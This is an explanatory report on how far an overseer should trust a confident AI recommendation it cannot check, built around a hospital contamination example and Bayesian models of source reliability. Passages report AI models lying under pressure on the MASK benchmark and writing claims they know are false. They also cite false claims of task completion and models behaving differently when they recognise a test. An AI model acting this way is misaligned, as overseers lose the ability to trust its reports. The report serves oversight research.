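# How much an overseer should update on a confident recommendation it cannot verify

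## What does it mean to update on advice you cannot check?

Someone updates on advice when they change their beliefs, and perhaps their plans, because a better-informed source has made a claim. Deciding how much to update is harder when they cannot examine the source's reasons. Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that reads its laboratory results, staffing records and building sensors. The system reports, with 95% confidence, that dangerous bacteria have colonised the water pipes of the intensive care unit, and it recommends closing the unit that night. Moving the patients will be expensive and will put some of them at risk. The hospital's doctors and engineers find nothing unusual in the same data, and none of them can follow how the system reached its conclusion. A firm whose AI system recommends dropping its main supplier, or a ministry whose system recommends culling a region's poultry,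 may be in the same position.

Philosophers have studied this problem in ordinary testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls it the Vulnerability problem. People seem to have no ground for a great many of their beliefs beyond a speaker's word, which looks like a weak basis. Plato and Locke both ranked testimony as an inferior source of belief because the hearer does not check the report and depends on the reliability and sincerity of others. The dependence can go deeper with AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that a human expert who does not give the details still shares with the listener a framework in which some of the reasoning can be reconstructed, while many AI systems return only an output.

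The *overseer* is the person or system that receives a recommendation and must decide what to believe and do about it, here the hospital's management. The *adviser* is the better-informed source, human or AI. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The adviser's *reliability* is the probability that its report is correct. *Calibration* is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 95% of the claims a well-calibrated adviser makes with 95% confidence are true. The hospital does not know whether its adviser is well calibrated, so it cannot simply adopt the 95% as its own credence.

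### Bayes' rule when the error rates are known

The standard account of how evidence should change a credence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Write H for the claim that the pipes are contaminated and E for the event that the adviser asserts it. Then

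P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left-hand side is the odds that the claim is true after the recommendation, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The second factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the recommendation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

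Suppose an adviser asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Each assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it multiplies the overseer's odds that the claim is true by 9. An overseer who began at 50% moves to 90% (odds of 9 to 1), while one who began at 1% moves to only about 8% (odds of 9 to 99). If 10 of 1,000 claims are true, the adviser asserts 9 of the true ones and 99 of the 990 false ones, so only 9 of its 108 assertions are correct.

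An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same pattern in a real population. About 0.87% of Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died during that year. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older therefore raises the probability that they died that year from 0.87% to 8.2%.

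If the adviser denies every claim it does not assert, it is right about 90% of all claims, true or false. It would still be a mistake to give each of its assertions a credence of 90%. For an improbable claim, nearly everything turns on how often the adviser asserts falsehoods:

| Asserts the claim if true | Asserts the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after, from 1% | Credence after, from 50% |
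|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9.2% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 64.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1% | 50% |

Removing all the adviser's misses barely raises the confidence of an overseer who started at 1%. Cutting its false alarm rate from 10% to 1% brings the same overseer almost to even odds. An adviser that recommends closure equally often whether or not the pipes are clean provides no evidence, however confident it sounds. The hospital therefore most needs to know how often this system would recommend closing the unit when the water was safe. That depends partly on how many hazards the system looks for. If it screens for a thousand possible faults a day and wrongly flags 1% of the absent ones, the hospital will get about ten false alarms daily.

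### Competence and honesty

An adviser can assert a falsehood because it is mistaken or because it does not report what it believes. Psychologists who study testimony separate these two causes. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, use the example of a carpenter, who has the expertise to give accurate information about types of wood but perhaps not about neurosurgery. If she has surplus wood to sell, she may also recommend it for jobs it does not suit, which is a problem of trustworthiness rather than expertise. Expertise and trustworthiness vary independently, and reliability depends on both. This report uses the terms competence (whether the adviser knows) and honesty (whether it says what it knows).

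Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure the same split in language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model several times, in neutral terms, about a simple factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and take a consistent answer as its belief. They then give the model a reason to state something false and record its statement. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the truth, and honesty is whether the statement matches the belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not. Among ten models whose figures they list, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

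Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). In 2026 the blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previewed results for seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with scale, and most of the new models fitted the earlier honesty trend, but two were much more honest than it predicted while also being at or near the top on accuracy. Greater competence therefore doesn't make a model honest, though it seems a developer can achieve both. The benchmark's prompts are designed to push models toward falsehood, so its lying rates are a poor guide to how often the same models lie in ordinary use.

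Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a model that was knowledgeable but not always honest. On a test of factual questions without web access, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, and better than every other Claude model. On the honesty benchmark MASK, it was less honest than other recent Claude models. When an operator's standing instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, even though it had identified the claim as false in its reasoning, partly because it judged the request "low-harm". But in a separate behavioural audit, Anthropic found that it falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models did. Honesty in one setting is therefore weak evidence of honesty in another. The hospital would want to know who wrote its system's instructions and whether anyone stands to gain from a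 closure.

Competence cannot make up for a lack of honesty. Imagine an adviser that always knows whether the pipes are contaminated. Nine times in ten it reports what it knows, and one time in ten it recommends closure regardless. It therefore recommends closure every time the pipes are contaminated and 10% of the time when they are not, which gives its recommendation a likelihood ratio of 10. More knowledge cannot raise that ratio, because the adviser already knows everything relevant. A fully honest adviser that gets 1% of cases wrong in each direction has a likelihood ratio of 99.

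### When the error rates are unknown

These calculations all took the two error rates as given, but in practice the overseer is unsure of them. This *second-order uncertainty*, about the adviser's reliability, is distinct from uncertainty about the claim itself. If the true-assertion rate is 90% and the hospital thinks the false-assertion rate could be anything from 1% to 50%, its starting credence of 1% rises to somewhere between 1.8% and 47.6% in the table, which is too wide a range to guide anyone.

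Laboratory studies of belief updating usually tell participants the error rates, for instance by drawing balls from urns of known composition. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) withheld them from about half of their 377 participants (DGP stands for data-generating process, the mechanism that turns facts into messages). Each participant looked at photographs of faces, estimated the probability that the person was over 21, and then saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Kovach and colleagues note that when the error rates are unknown, Bayes' rule gives no unique right answer without further assumptions about how the messages arise. The rule still constrains an overseer in the same position, but the overseer has to supply the likelihoods. Formal models do this by assigning a probability to the source's reliability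 and revising it along with the probability of the claim.

An overseer can estimate an adviser's error rates by testing it beforehand, but this helps only if the adviser behaves in use as it did in the test. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, was 35%. Citing the 43% figure, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, an overseer cannot tell whether the error rates from testing are too low, too high or about right.

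### Three kinds of uncheckable advice

Advice can be uncheckable in different ways, and the differences affect how much the overseer can ever learn about the adviser.

Some advice cannot be checked in time. Suppose a system recommends closing a hospital unit tonight because of bacteria in the water. A laboratory could culture a sample to find out whether the bacteria are there, but the culture takes days. The hospital must decide before it has the result, though it will learn later whether the system was right. Over many such cases, it can record how often the system raises false alarms and how often it misses bacteria, provided that it also takes samples on days when the system raises no alarm.

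Other advice *costs too much* to check. Opening every wall and testing every pipe might cost more than the closure would. The overseer can instead check a random sample of recommendations thoroughly and use the results to estimate how far to trust the rest. The estimate will be rough if the sample is small, and the sample can miss rare errors, which matters most when a single error would be a disaster.

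The third kind is advice the overseer *cannot check at all*, even with all the resources it has. Suppose the adviser claims that three patients would die over the coming month if the unit stayed open. Once the hospital closes the unit, nobody will observe what would have happened. A later culture could confirm that the bacteria were present, but not that the patients would have died. The hospital also cannot evaluate the adviser's reasoning if it rests on patterns in the data that no person can discern. The hospital can then only rely on what it knows about the adviser from questions with checkable answers, and assume that the adviser is as competent and honest on the others.

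Unlike the advice about the hospital's pipes, a proof written in a formal language can be checked by a computer. A small program tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A reader doesn't need to know whether the model was competent or honest, because the program would reject a faulty step from any author. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is far less work than following the proof.

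### What to believe and what to do

The hospital has to decide how much to believe that the pipes are contaminated and whether to close the unit. These questions are easy to confuse because the recommendation contains both a claim and a proposed act.

The first question is what credence to have in the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether a better-informed adviser's verdict should replace an overseer's own reasons or only add to them. Those who favor replacement argue that if the adviser is more accurate than you, mixing in your own judgment will tend to make you less accurate. Lange argues for addition. On that view, a doctor gives a proven AI system's output great weight, but does not defer to it when the question falls outside the domain where the system has been validated, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the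 doctor has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. These conditions are sensible, though the second is hard to apply to advice of the third kind, where errors may never come to light.

Bayes' rule also includes the overseer's own reasons, through the prior odds. But the overseer must take care with evidence that both parties hold. The hospital's engineers think contamination is unlikely because the sensor readings look normal, and the AI system has read the same sensors. The relevant likelihood ratio is therefore how often the system raises the alarm on days with normal readings when the pipes are contaminated, divided by how often it does so on such days when they are clean. The average ratio over all days could be quite different.

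The second question is what to do, which depends on how much harm each mistake would cause as well as on the credence. The hospital might be right to close the unit at 8% if an outbreak would kill many patients and the move would harm few, and it might be right to keep the unit open at 90% if the patients are too ill to move and the infection is treatable. It also has options between obeying and refusing. It could fit filters to the taps, switch to bottled water, move only the patients with weak immune systems and send off a sample that evening, even if it thinks the pipes are probably clean.

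## How far should one report move you when the source's reliability is unknown?

The hospital's managers can replace their range of 1.8% to 47.6% with a single credence by assigning a probability to each possible false-assertion rate. If they consider all rates from 1% to 50% equally likely, the average rate is 25.5%. The system asserts 90% of true claims, so the likelihood ratio is 90 / 25.5, or about 3.5, and their credence should rise from 1% to 3.4%. They would get the same result if they gave rates of 1% and 50% a probability of one half each, because the weight of a single report depends only on the average rate.

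### Why only the average counts for one report

The calculation is simplest when errors are symmetric. One number, r, is then both the probability that the source asserts a true claim and the probability that it denies a false one. An overseer who knew r would use a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r). Now suppose the overseer is unsure of r, and that the source's reliability has no bearing on whether this particular claim is true. The probability of hearing the claim if it is true is the average of r over all the possibilities, written E[r]. The probability of hearing it if it is false is the average of 1 − r, so

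likelihood ratio = E[r] / (1 − E[r])

One report should move an overseer equally whether it knows the source is right 80% of the time or thinks the source's reliability is equally likely to be 99% or 61%. The average reliability is 80% in both cases, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 4. It moves a credence of 50% to 80%, and a credence of 1% to 3.9%.

If a source is equally likely to be 99% or 61% reliable, its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Imagine 200 true claims and 200 false ones, with each version of the source judging half of each. The two versions assert 99 and 61 of the true claims, or 160 in all. They assert 1 and 39 of the false ones, or 40 in all, and 160 / 40 is 4. Averaging the two versions' likelihood ratios, 99 and about 1.6, gives about 50. This overstates the evidence because false assertions come mostly from the less reliable version.

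Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, derive the same formula for people who exchange messages in a network. They assume symmetric errors for simplicity. Without that assumption, the likelihood ratio is the average true-assertion rate divided by the average false-assertion rate, as in the hospital's calculation. They also assume that whether the source speaks doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or how reliable the source is. This second assumption may fail, because careless advisers may speak up more often than careful ones. If the 61% version of the source volunteers an opinion ten times as often as the 99% version, then an opinion probably comes from the worse version. The average reliability behind it is 0.64, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.8.

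### Where the spread matters

The two sources warrant different updates once the overseer gets a second piece of evidence. Suppose each source reports twice on the same claim, with errors that are independent given r. The likelihood ratio of two agreeing reports is E[r²] / E[(1 − r)²].

| | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.99 or 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one report | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of two agreeing reports | 16 | 8.9 |
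| Average reliability after one verified success | 0.8 | 0.845 |
| Average reliability after one verified error | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The second report from the uncertain source multiplies the odds by only 2.2, compared with 4 for the first. If the claim is false, the source has already made one mistake, so it is probably the version that is right 61% of the time, and the chance of a second mistake is 38%. More generally, if the source's accuracy has mean μ and variance σ², the likelihood ratio for two reports is (μ² + σ²) / ((1 − μ)² + σ²). The variance adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1 for any source that is right more often than not.

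By contrast, one verified correct answer from the second source makes the 99% version more likely (62% instead of 50%) and raises the average reliability to 0.845. One verified error makes that version very unlikely and lowers the average to 0.62. Either result from the first source would teach the overseer nothing about that source, because the overseer was already certain of its reliability. Testing an adviser is useful only when the overseer is unsure how reliable it is, and a wide spread of possible reliabilities is the best reason to test before relying on a second or third report.

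How much a repeated report adds depends on where the errors come from. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives an example in which repetition works very well. The Miller–Rabin test, which computers use to find large prime numbers, always passes a prime and passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 4. Since the test draws fresh random numbers on every run, ten passes multiply the odds by about a million. An AI system that misreads a sensor, however, will probably misread it again when someone repeats the question. If its second answer simply repeats the first, the two answers together have the same likelihood ratio as the first alone.

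### Reliable or random

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source whose reliability is all or nothing. With probability ρ the source is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which says yes with probability a whether the claim is true or false. They had scientific instruments in mind, and allowed for a hypothesis that an instrument can test only through one of its consequences. The version for direct testimony is simpler. If E is a report that H is true,

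P(E | H) = ρ + (1 − ρ)a

P(E | not-H) = (1 − ρ)a

A true claim can be asserted by either kind of source, but only a randomiser can assert a false one. If h is the overseer's prior credence in the claim, Bayes' rule gives new credences in the claim and in the source:

P(H | E) = h[ρ + (1 − ρ)a] / [hρ + (1 − ρ)a]

P(reliable | E) = hρ / [hρ + (1 − ρ)a]

If an overseer is 90% sure that the source is reliable, and thinks an unreliable source would answer at random and say yes half the time, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. It raises a credence from 50% to 95% and leaves trust in the source at 90%. With a prior of 1%, the same report raises the credence to only 16% and lowers trust in the source from 90% to 15%.

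Suppose sources judge 10,000 claims, each with a prior of 1%, so that 100 are true. Reliable sources judge 9,000 of them, including 90 of the true ones, and assert only those 90. Randomisers judge the other 1,000 and assert 500, of which 5 are true. The overseer hears 590 assertions, of which 95 are true (16%) and 90 come from reliable sources (15%). About 85% of the assertions are therefore guesses, even though nine sources in ten are reliable. In general, an assertion raises trust in its source when the prior credence in the claim is above a, the rate at which randomisers assert claims, and lowers it when the prior is below a.

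Real sources do not answer at random, but *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) defends the randomiser as a minimal model for a listener who has no idea how an unreliable source arrives at its answers. The assumption that reliable sources never err is also unrealistic, but it favours the source, so allowing for honest mistakes would make the 16% smaller.

A second report can help a great deal, a little or not at all. If the same source says yes again, and a randomiser would have chosen its second answer afresh, the likelihood ratio for the two reports is 37 and the credence reaches 27%. If two separate sources say yes, the ratio is 19 × 19 = 361 and the credence reaches 78%. But Bovens and Hartmann show that separate sources are not always better. When trust is low and a randomiser would rarely say yes, hearing yes twice from one source is good evidence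 that it is not a randomiser. For example, if ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.1, two reports from one source have a ratio of 26, while one report from each of two sources gives a ratio of only about 12.

They also found cases in which a second positive report lowers confidence in the hypothesis. Something similar happens if the hospital's system also reports an unrelated fault that the managers consider 1% likely. Two improbable alarms make it nearly certain that the system is unreliable, which lowers the managers' credence in the contamination from 16% to 1.4%.

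Agreement between independent sources raises trust in them. In the example with ρ = 0.9, trust in the first source falls from 90% to 15% after its own report, then recovers to 74% when a second source agrees and 93% when a third does. Madsen and colleagues found this U-shape in people's judgements. Their participants lowered their trust again on learning that the sources had all attended the same poor school, and two copies of one AI model have much more in common than two graduates of one school.

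### The limit on what one report can do

These results illustrate a limit that holds for any source. The numerator of the likelihood ratio, P(E | H), cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of hearing the claim if it is false.

| Chance of hearing the claim if it is false | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest credence, from 1% | Highest credence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
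| 5% | 20 | 16.8% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 95.3% | 99.95% |

To share the AI system's 95% confidence, managers who began at 1% would have to move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 19 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1,881. They would have to believe that the system raises this alarm less than about once in every 1,900 cases of clean pipes. In the Bovens–Hartmann model with a = 0.5, they would have to be 99.9% sure that the system was reliable. To establish such a low false-alarm rate with the usual 95% confidence, they would have to test the system on about 5,600 clean cases without a false alarm.

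The chance of hearing the claim if it is false includes every way that could happen. Suppose the managers think there is a 1% chance that a fault or tampering would make the system recommend closure tonight whatever the state of the pipes. That alone caps their credence at about 50%, however good the system is the other 99% of the time. Small doubts about an adviser hardly matter for ordinary claims, but for very improbable ones they can outweigh everything else the overseer knows about the adviser.

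A more specific message can raise the limit. If an unreliable system would pick one of a hundred possible faults at random, then a is 0.01 for each fault. With ρ = 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 901 and the managers' credence rises from 1% to 90%. Similarly, a stranger who correctly describes an odd detail of your house is convincing because few people would guess it by chance. The argument assumes that errors are spread over many possible claims, but a faulty sensor may produce the same false alarm every time, and an adviser that lies to get the unit closed has no reason to name any other fault. So the managers need to ask how the system would come to make this particular claim if it were false.

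### Sources that are systematically wrong

The worst source in the Bovens–Hartmann model is a random one. The philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere developed a model that also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. It represents the overseer's trust as a probability distribution over every value of r from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). As Vallinder and Olsson explain, the overseer updates the claim using only the average of this distribution, by the formula E[r] / (1 − E[r]). The overseer then revises the distribution itself. If c is the credence in the claim before the report, the new weight on each value of r is proportional to

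old weight × [rc + (1 − r)(1 − c)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that a source of reliability r would assert this claim. It rises with r if c is above 50% and falls with r if c is below 50%. An expected message therefore increases the overseer's trust in the source and an unexpected one reduces it, however reliable the overseer thought the source was before.

A single implausible claim can greatly lower the overseer's estimate of a source's reliability. If the source that is either 99% or 61% reliable asserts a claim with a prior of 1%, the estimate drops from 80% to 63%. A verified error would have lowered it only slightly further, to 62%, because the overseer was already 99% sure that the claim was false.

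When the average is below 0.5, the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the source's assertion counts against the claim. This makes sense for a thermometer with its scale upside down, or a salesman who always praises the worse car. But Merdes and colleagues are troubled by how much depends on the starting point. Two people who put the average at 0.6 and 0.4 will update in opposite directions on the same report, and someone who puts it at exactly 0.5 will learn nothing about the claim.

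### The adviser's probability as data

So far the source has said only yes or no. The hospital's system gave a probability, and there is a general method for dealing with that too. *Supra-Bayesianism* treats an expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence, like a reading on a dial. In her survey of the field, Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, traces the idea to work by Morris in the 1970s, which compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The likelihood ratio for a stated probability x is

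P(adviser states x | H) / P(adviser states x | not-H)

The overseer has to supply both probabilities. Morris suggested imagining that an honest clairvoyant has revealed that the event will happen, then asking what the expert would be likely to say. Suppose the managers think their system would state 95% in 40% of cases with a real fault and in 2% of cases without one. The ratio is 20, so their credence rises from 1% to 17%. If a less confident system stated 60% at those same rates, its 60% would have the same effect. An adviser that only repeats the overseer's opinion has a ratio of 1, since it would do so whether or not the opinion was correct.

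Both models of yes-or-no reports are special cases of this approach, with particular assumptions about where the likelihoods come from. The approach is just Bayes' rule, so it is hard to fault as a description of ideal reasoning. But Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that it is poor guidance for real policymakers, for four reasons.

Using Bayes' rule to update on expert reports would take a lot of work. An overseer would need likelihoods for every expert, every proposition and every probability the expert might state, including how the experts depend on one another. Experts also often raise possibilities that their listeners have never considered, so the listeners have no prior to update. Roussos gives the example of a weather app that announces a 30% chance of a hurricane in London.

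The other two objections concern experts whom the listener has good reason to trust. First, it seems wrong for the answer to depend on an ignorant person's prior, since people consult experts to replace it. Second, the app's 30% affects the calculation only through the listener's opinion of how likely the app was to display that number, even though the listener's credence ought to be close to 30%. Roussos prefers a rule by which the listener adopts the expert's probability.

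Defenders of supra-Bayesianism can reply that a rational person need not do the sums, just as nobody solves equations to catch a ball. They can also say that the method is right to give the number no weight in itself, because this lets the listener consider who reported it and in what circumstances. The strength of these replies depends on the adviser. Roussos explicitly considers experts who have given no cause for suspicion. The hospital does not know whether its system is such an expert, and a rule that assumes it is would skip the question the managers most need to answer. The objection about ignorant priors is more serious for them. If their 1% comes from years of water tests, it should count for a lot, but if it is only a feeling that such things don't happen here, the 17% is no better founded.

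### Can an overseer judge a source by what it says?

In both yes-or-no models, the overseer learns about the source from how plausible its claims are, which researchers call *expectation-based* updating. In *outcome-based* updating, the overseer instead compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true. Expectation-based updating is appealing because it needs no verified answers, so it could in principle work for advice that nobody can check.

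Merdes and colleagues tested how well it works by extending earlier simulations of Olsson's model from *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018). In each run, a simulated agent received ten reports on one claim from one source. The researchers varied both the source's true reliability and how often claims were true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran every combination 1,000 times. The agents began with an average trust of about two thirds. One followed a version of the Bovens–Hartmann model, one followed Olsson's, and a third kept its trust fixed at 0.66.

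When the agents started with a credence of 50% in the claim, all three were about equally accurate, so revising their trust had gained the first two almost nothing. None of them coped with sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson's model can represent such sources. An agent that starts out mildly trusting comes to believe a consistent liar. Each new lie then matches what the agent expects to hear, which raises its trust further.

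Information about how often such claims are true helped Olsson's agent estimate a source's reliability, mainly when the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. In those cases it did better than the other agents with sources that were usually wrong, though it still made large errors. But with very reliable sources and extreme base rates, it did worse than the agent with fixed trust, because its prior expectations were so strong that it virtually ignored the reports. An overseer in that position would dismiss a good adviser in the rare cases where the adviser had something important to say.

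These agents go wrong partly because they update one report at a time and treat their latest trust and latest credence as independent, which is only an approximation. For the source that is either 99% or 61% reliable and a claim with a prior of 50%, the first report leaves the agent's trust unchanged, so the agent gives the second report a likelihood ratio of 4 as well and reaches 94%. The correct answer is 90%, because the two reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 8.9. This method can also make the final credence depend on the order in which the reports arrive, which is hard to justify.

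The correct method is to consider all the reports together each time a new one arrives. Merdes and colleagues object that trust then plays no real role, because the agent could reach the same result in one step from its original priors. This seems too strong, since the first report reduces the second report's ratio from 4 to 2.2 through what it reveals about the source. Their related objection, that the overseer's initial trust never stops affecting the result, is harder to answer. A source that is right 90% of the time about a true claim produces the same pattern of reports as one that is wrong 90% of the time about a false claim, so more reports cannot distinguish the two. With a prior of 50% and the initial trust from the simulations, nine yeses out of ten justify a credence of 83%, and 900 out of 1,000 justify 90%. The credence will stay at 90% however many more reports arrive in the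 same proportion.

It is reasonable to distrust a source for saying something implausible. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, 85% of the sources that assert a claim with a 1% prior probability are unreliable. But if the overseer's prior beliefs are wrong, this method will make it distrust the advisers who could correct them. The overseer could also count the same evidence twice. The 16% probability that the claim is true already accounts for the fall in trust. An overseer who first lowers trust to 15% because the claim is implausible, and then uses that figure to weigh the same claim, will get 1.4%, which would be right if the source had made two implausible claims.

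### Do people do this?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people judge sources by their claims, at least to some extent. Participants read short statements, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and learned that the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing the claims were from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. Ratings rose by 1.8 points when the speaker was reliable and fell by 0.7 when the speaker was unreliable. In a replication with 79 people, they rose by 2.2 and fell by 1.7.

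The paper presents the falls as support for Olsson's model, since a randomiser's reports should have no effect. Another possible explanation is that participants, who first saw each claim without a speaker, assumed it came from a respectable source. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove the support this assumption had given the claim.

In two other experiments, people rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the claim. In the first, with 131 participants, expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.1. In the replication, the increase for expected claims was similar, but the fall for unexpected ones was only 0.2 and could have been due to chance. In a final experiment with 416 people, a speaker made one claim and then a second on a neutral topic. People found the second claim more convincing, by 0.64 points, if the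 first had been expected rather than unexpected, even though nobody had asked them to think about reliability. These ratings are not probabilities, so they can confirm the direction of the models' predictions but not the size.

People do not always discount surprising advice enough. In an age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, when participants were nearly sure that a person was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their average credence that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 32%. Based on the AI's error rates, which the researchers gave to half of the participants, it should have risen to about 7%. The larger increase may have been more reasonable than it looks, because participants had little reason to be nearly sure. Their first guesses were right only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI.

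An overseer may also be an AI system. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measured how far two language models, Gemma and Qwen, shifted towards a predictor's answer on multiple-choice questions when the prompt stated the predictor's accuracy. Both moved substantially towards the predictor's answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance level, or 0%. On Olsson's model, they should have moved away from the answer of a source that is always wrong.

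Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people could recognise a bad AI adviser without being told the right answers. Participants discussed science and logic questions with an assistant that always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. The models would predict this kind of failure. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose early questions that participants felt confident about, but had answered correctly only half the time. Both assistants therefore agreed with each participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could tell almost nothing about an assistant's accuracy from how plausible its answers seemed. When participants learned the correct answer after each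 conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%.

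## Should you take over an expert's probability as your own?

The rule that Roussos prefers to supra-Bayesianism, by which a listener adopts the expert's probability, is a form of the *Reflection* principle. On learning that the expert's credence in a claim is x, you should make your own credence x. If π stands for your credences and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, then

π(H | P(H) = x) = x

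Managers who reflected the hospital's system in this way would move from 1% to 95% on its word alone.

Reflection is compatible with Bayes' rule because its formula describes a conditional credence, which the managers have before the system reports anything. They reflect the system only if they already expect 95% of the alarms it raises with 95% confidence to be true. For a claim with a prior of 1%, that means a likelihood ratio of 1,881. Theories of deference address which experts deserve that much trust, and whether a weaker form of deference is enough for the rest.

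### Experts who doubt themselves

In this literature, "the expert" is whichever candidate is in fact the best judge, and a listener may not know who that is. Suppose Alice knows that the expert is either Bob or Carol. Bob is 80% confident that he is the expert and 20% confident that Carol is. If Alice supposes that the expert's credences are Bob's, then on that supposition Bob is the expert, and by the laws of probability she must be 100% confident that he is. But Reflection requires her to adopt all the expert's credences, including Bob's 80% confidence that he is the expert, so she cannot meet both requirements.

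Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that it is the expert. You cannot take over an expert's probability as your own on every question while leaving open that the expert is modest. This is a problem because self-doubt is hardly a reason to ignore an expert. For example, an AI system that allows a 20% chance that a rival system reads the data better may still be well worth listening to.

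Dorst gives another example in *Evidence*. The expert is either you or Imani. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you think it is equally likely to be either of you. You then learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Reflection would keep you at 50%. But Imani is certain, not 50% confident, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should fall to zero. Reflection goes wrong here because you learned what the expert's opinion was, which the expert did not know when forming it.

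*New Reflection* repairs this. On learning what the expert's credences are, you adopt the credences the expert would have if it learned the same thing:

π(H | P = ρ) = ρ(H | P = ρ)

Here ρ is a particular set of credences, such as Bob's. If Bob learned that he was the expert, he would be certain that he was, so Alice should be certain of it too. This removes the contradiction.

New Reflection, however, is too weak to describe deference. Dorst and colleagues show this with an "anti-expert". In the hospital case, suppose the managers think contamination is 50% likely, and know that the system's credence in contamination is 20% when the pipes are contaminated and 80% when they are clean. If they learn that its credence is 80%, they can be sure that the pipes are clean. The system would conclude the same if it learned its own credence, so the managers satisfy New Reflection. Yet nobody should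 let the system make decisions, even though its credence is very informative. If it bet for the managers at even odds on the state of the pipes, it would lose every time.

Dorst compares good guidance to having both a map and a compass. The map helps walkers who already know something about where they are, and the compass points reliably north. New Reflection provides at most the map. It governs how to combine the expert's opinions with new information but does not require those opinions to point towards the truth.

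### Total trust

Dorst's remedy is to replace "exactly x" with "at least t". If an expert's credence tends to be higher when a claim is true, then learning that it is at least t can never be evidence against the claim, though learning that it is exactly t can be. In the Imani example, the expert's credence had to be either 50% or 100%. Learning that it was exactly 50% ruled out 100% and so was evidence against Imani's claim, whereas you already knew it was at least 50%.

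Dorst and colleagues extend this idea from probabilities to estimates of any quantity, such as the number of infections or the cost of a closure. You *totally trust* an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

where E is your own expected value. It follows that when the expert's estimate is at most t, yours is at most t as well.

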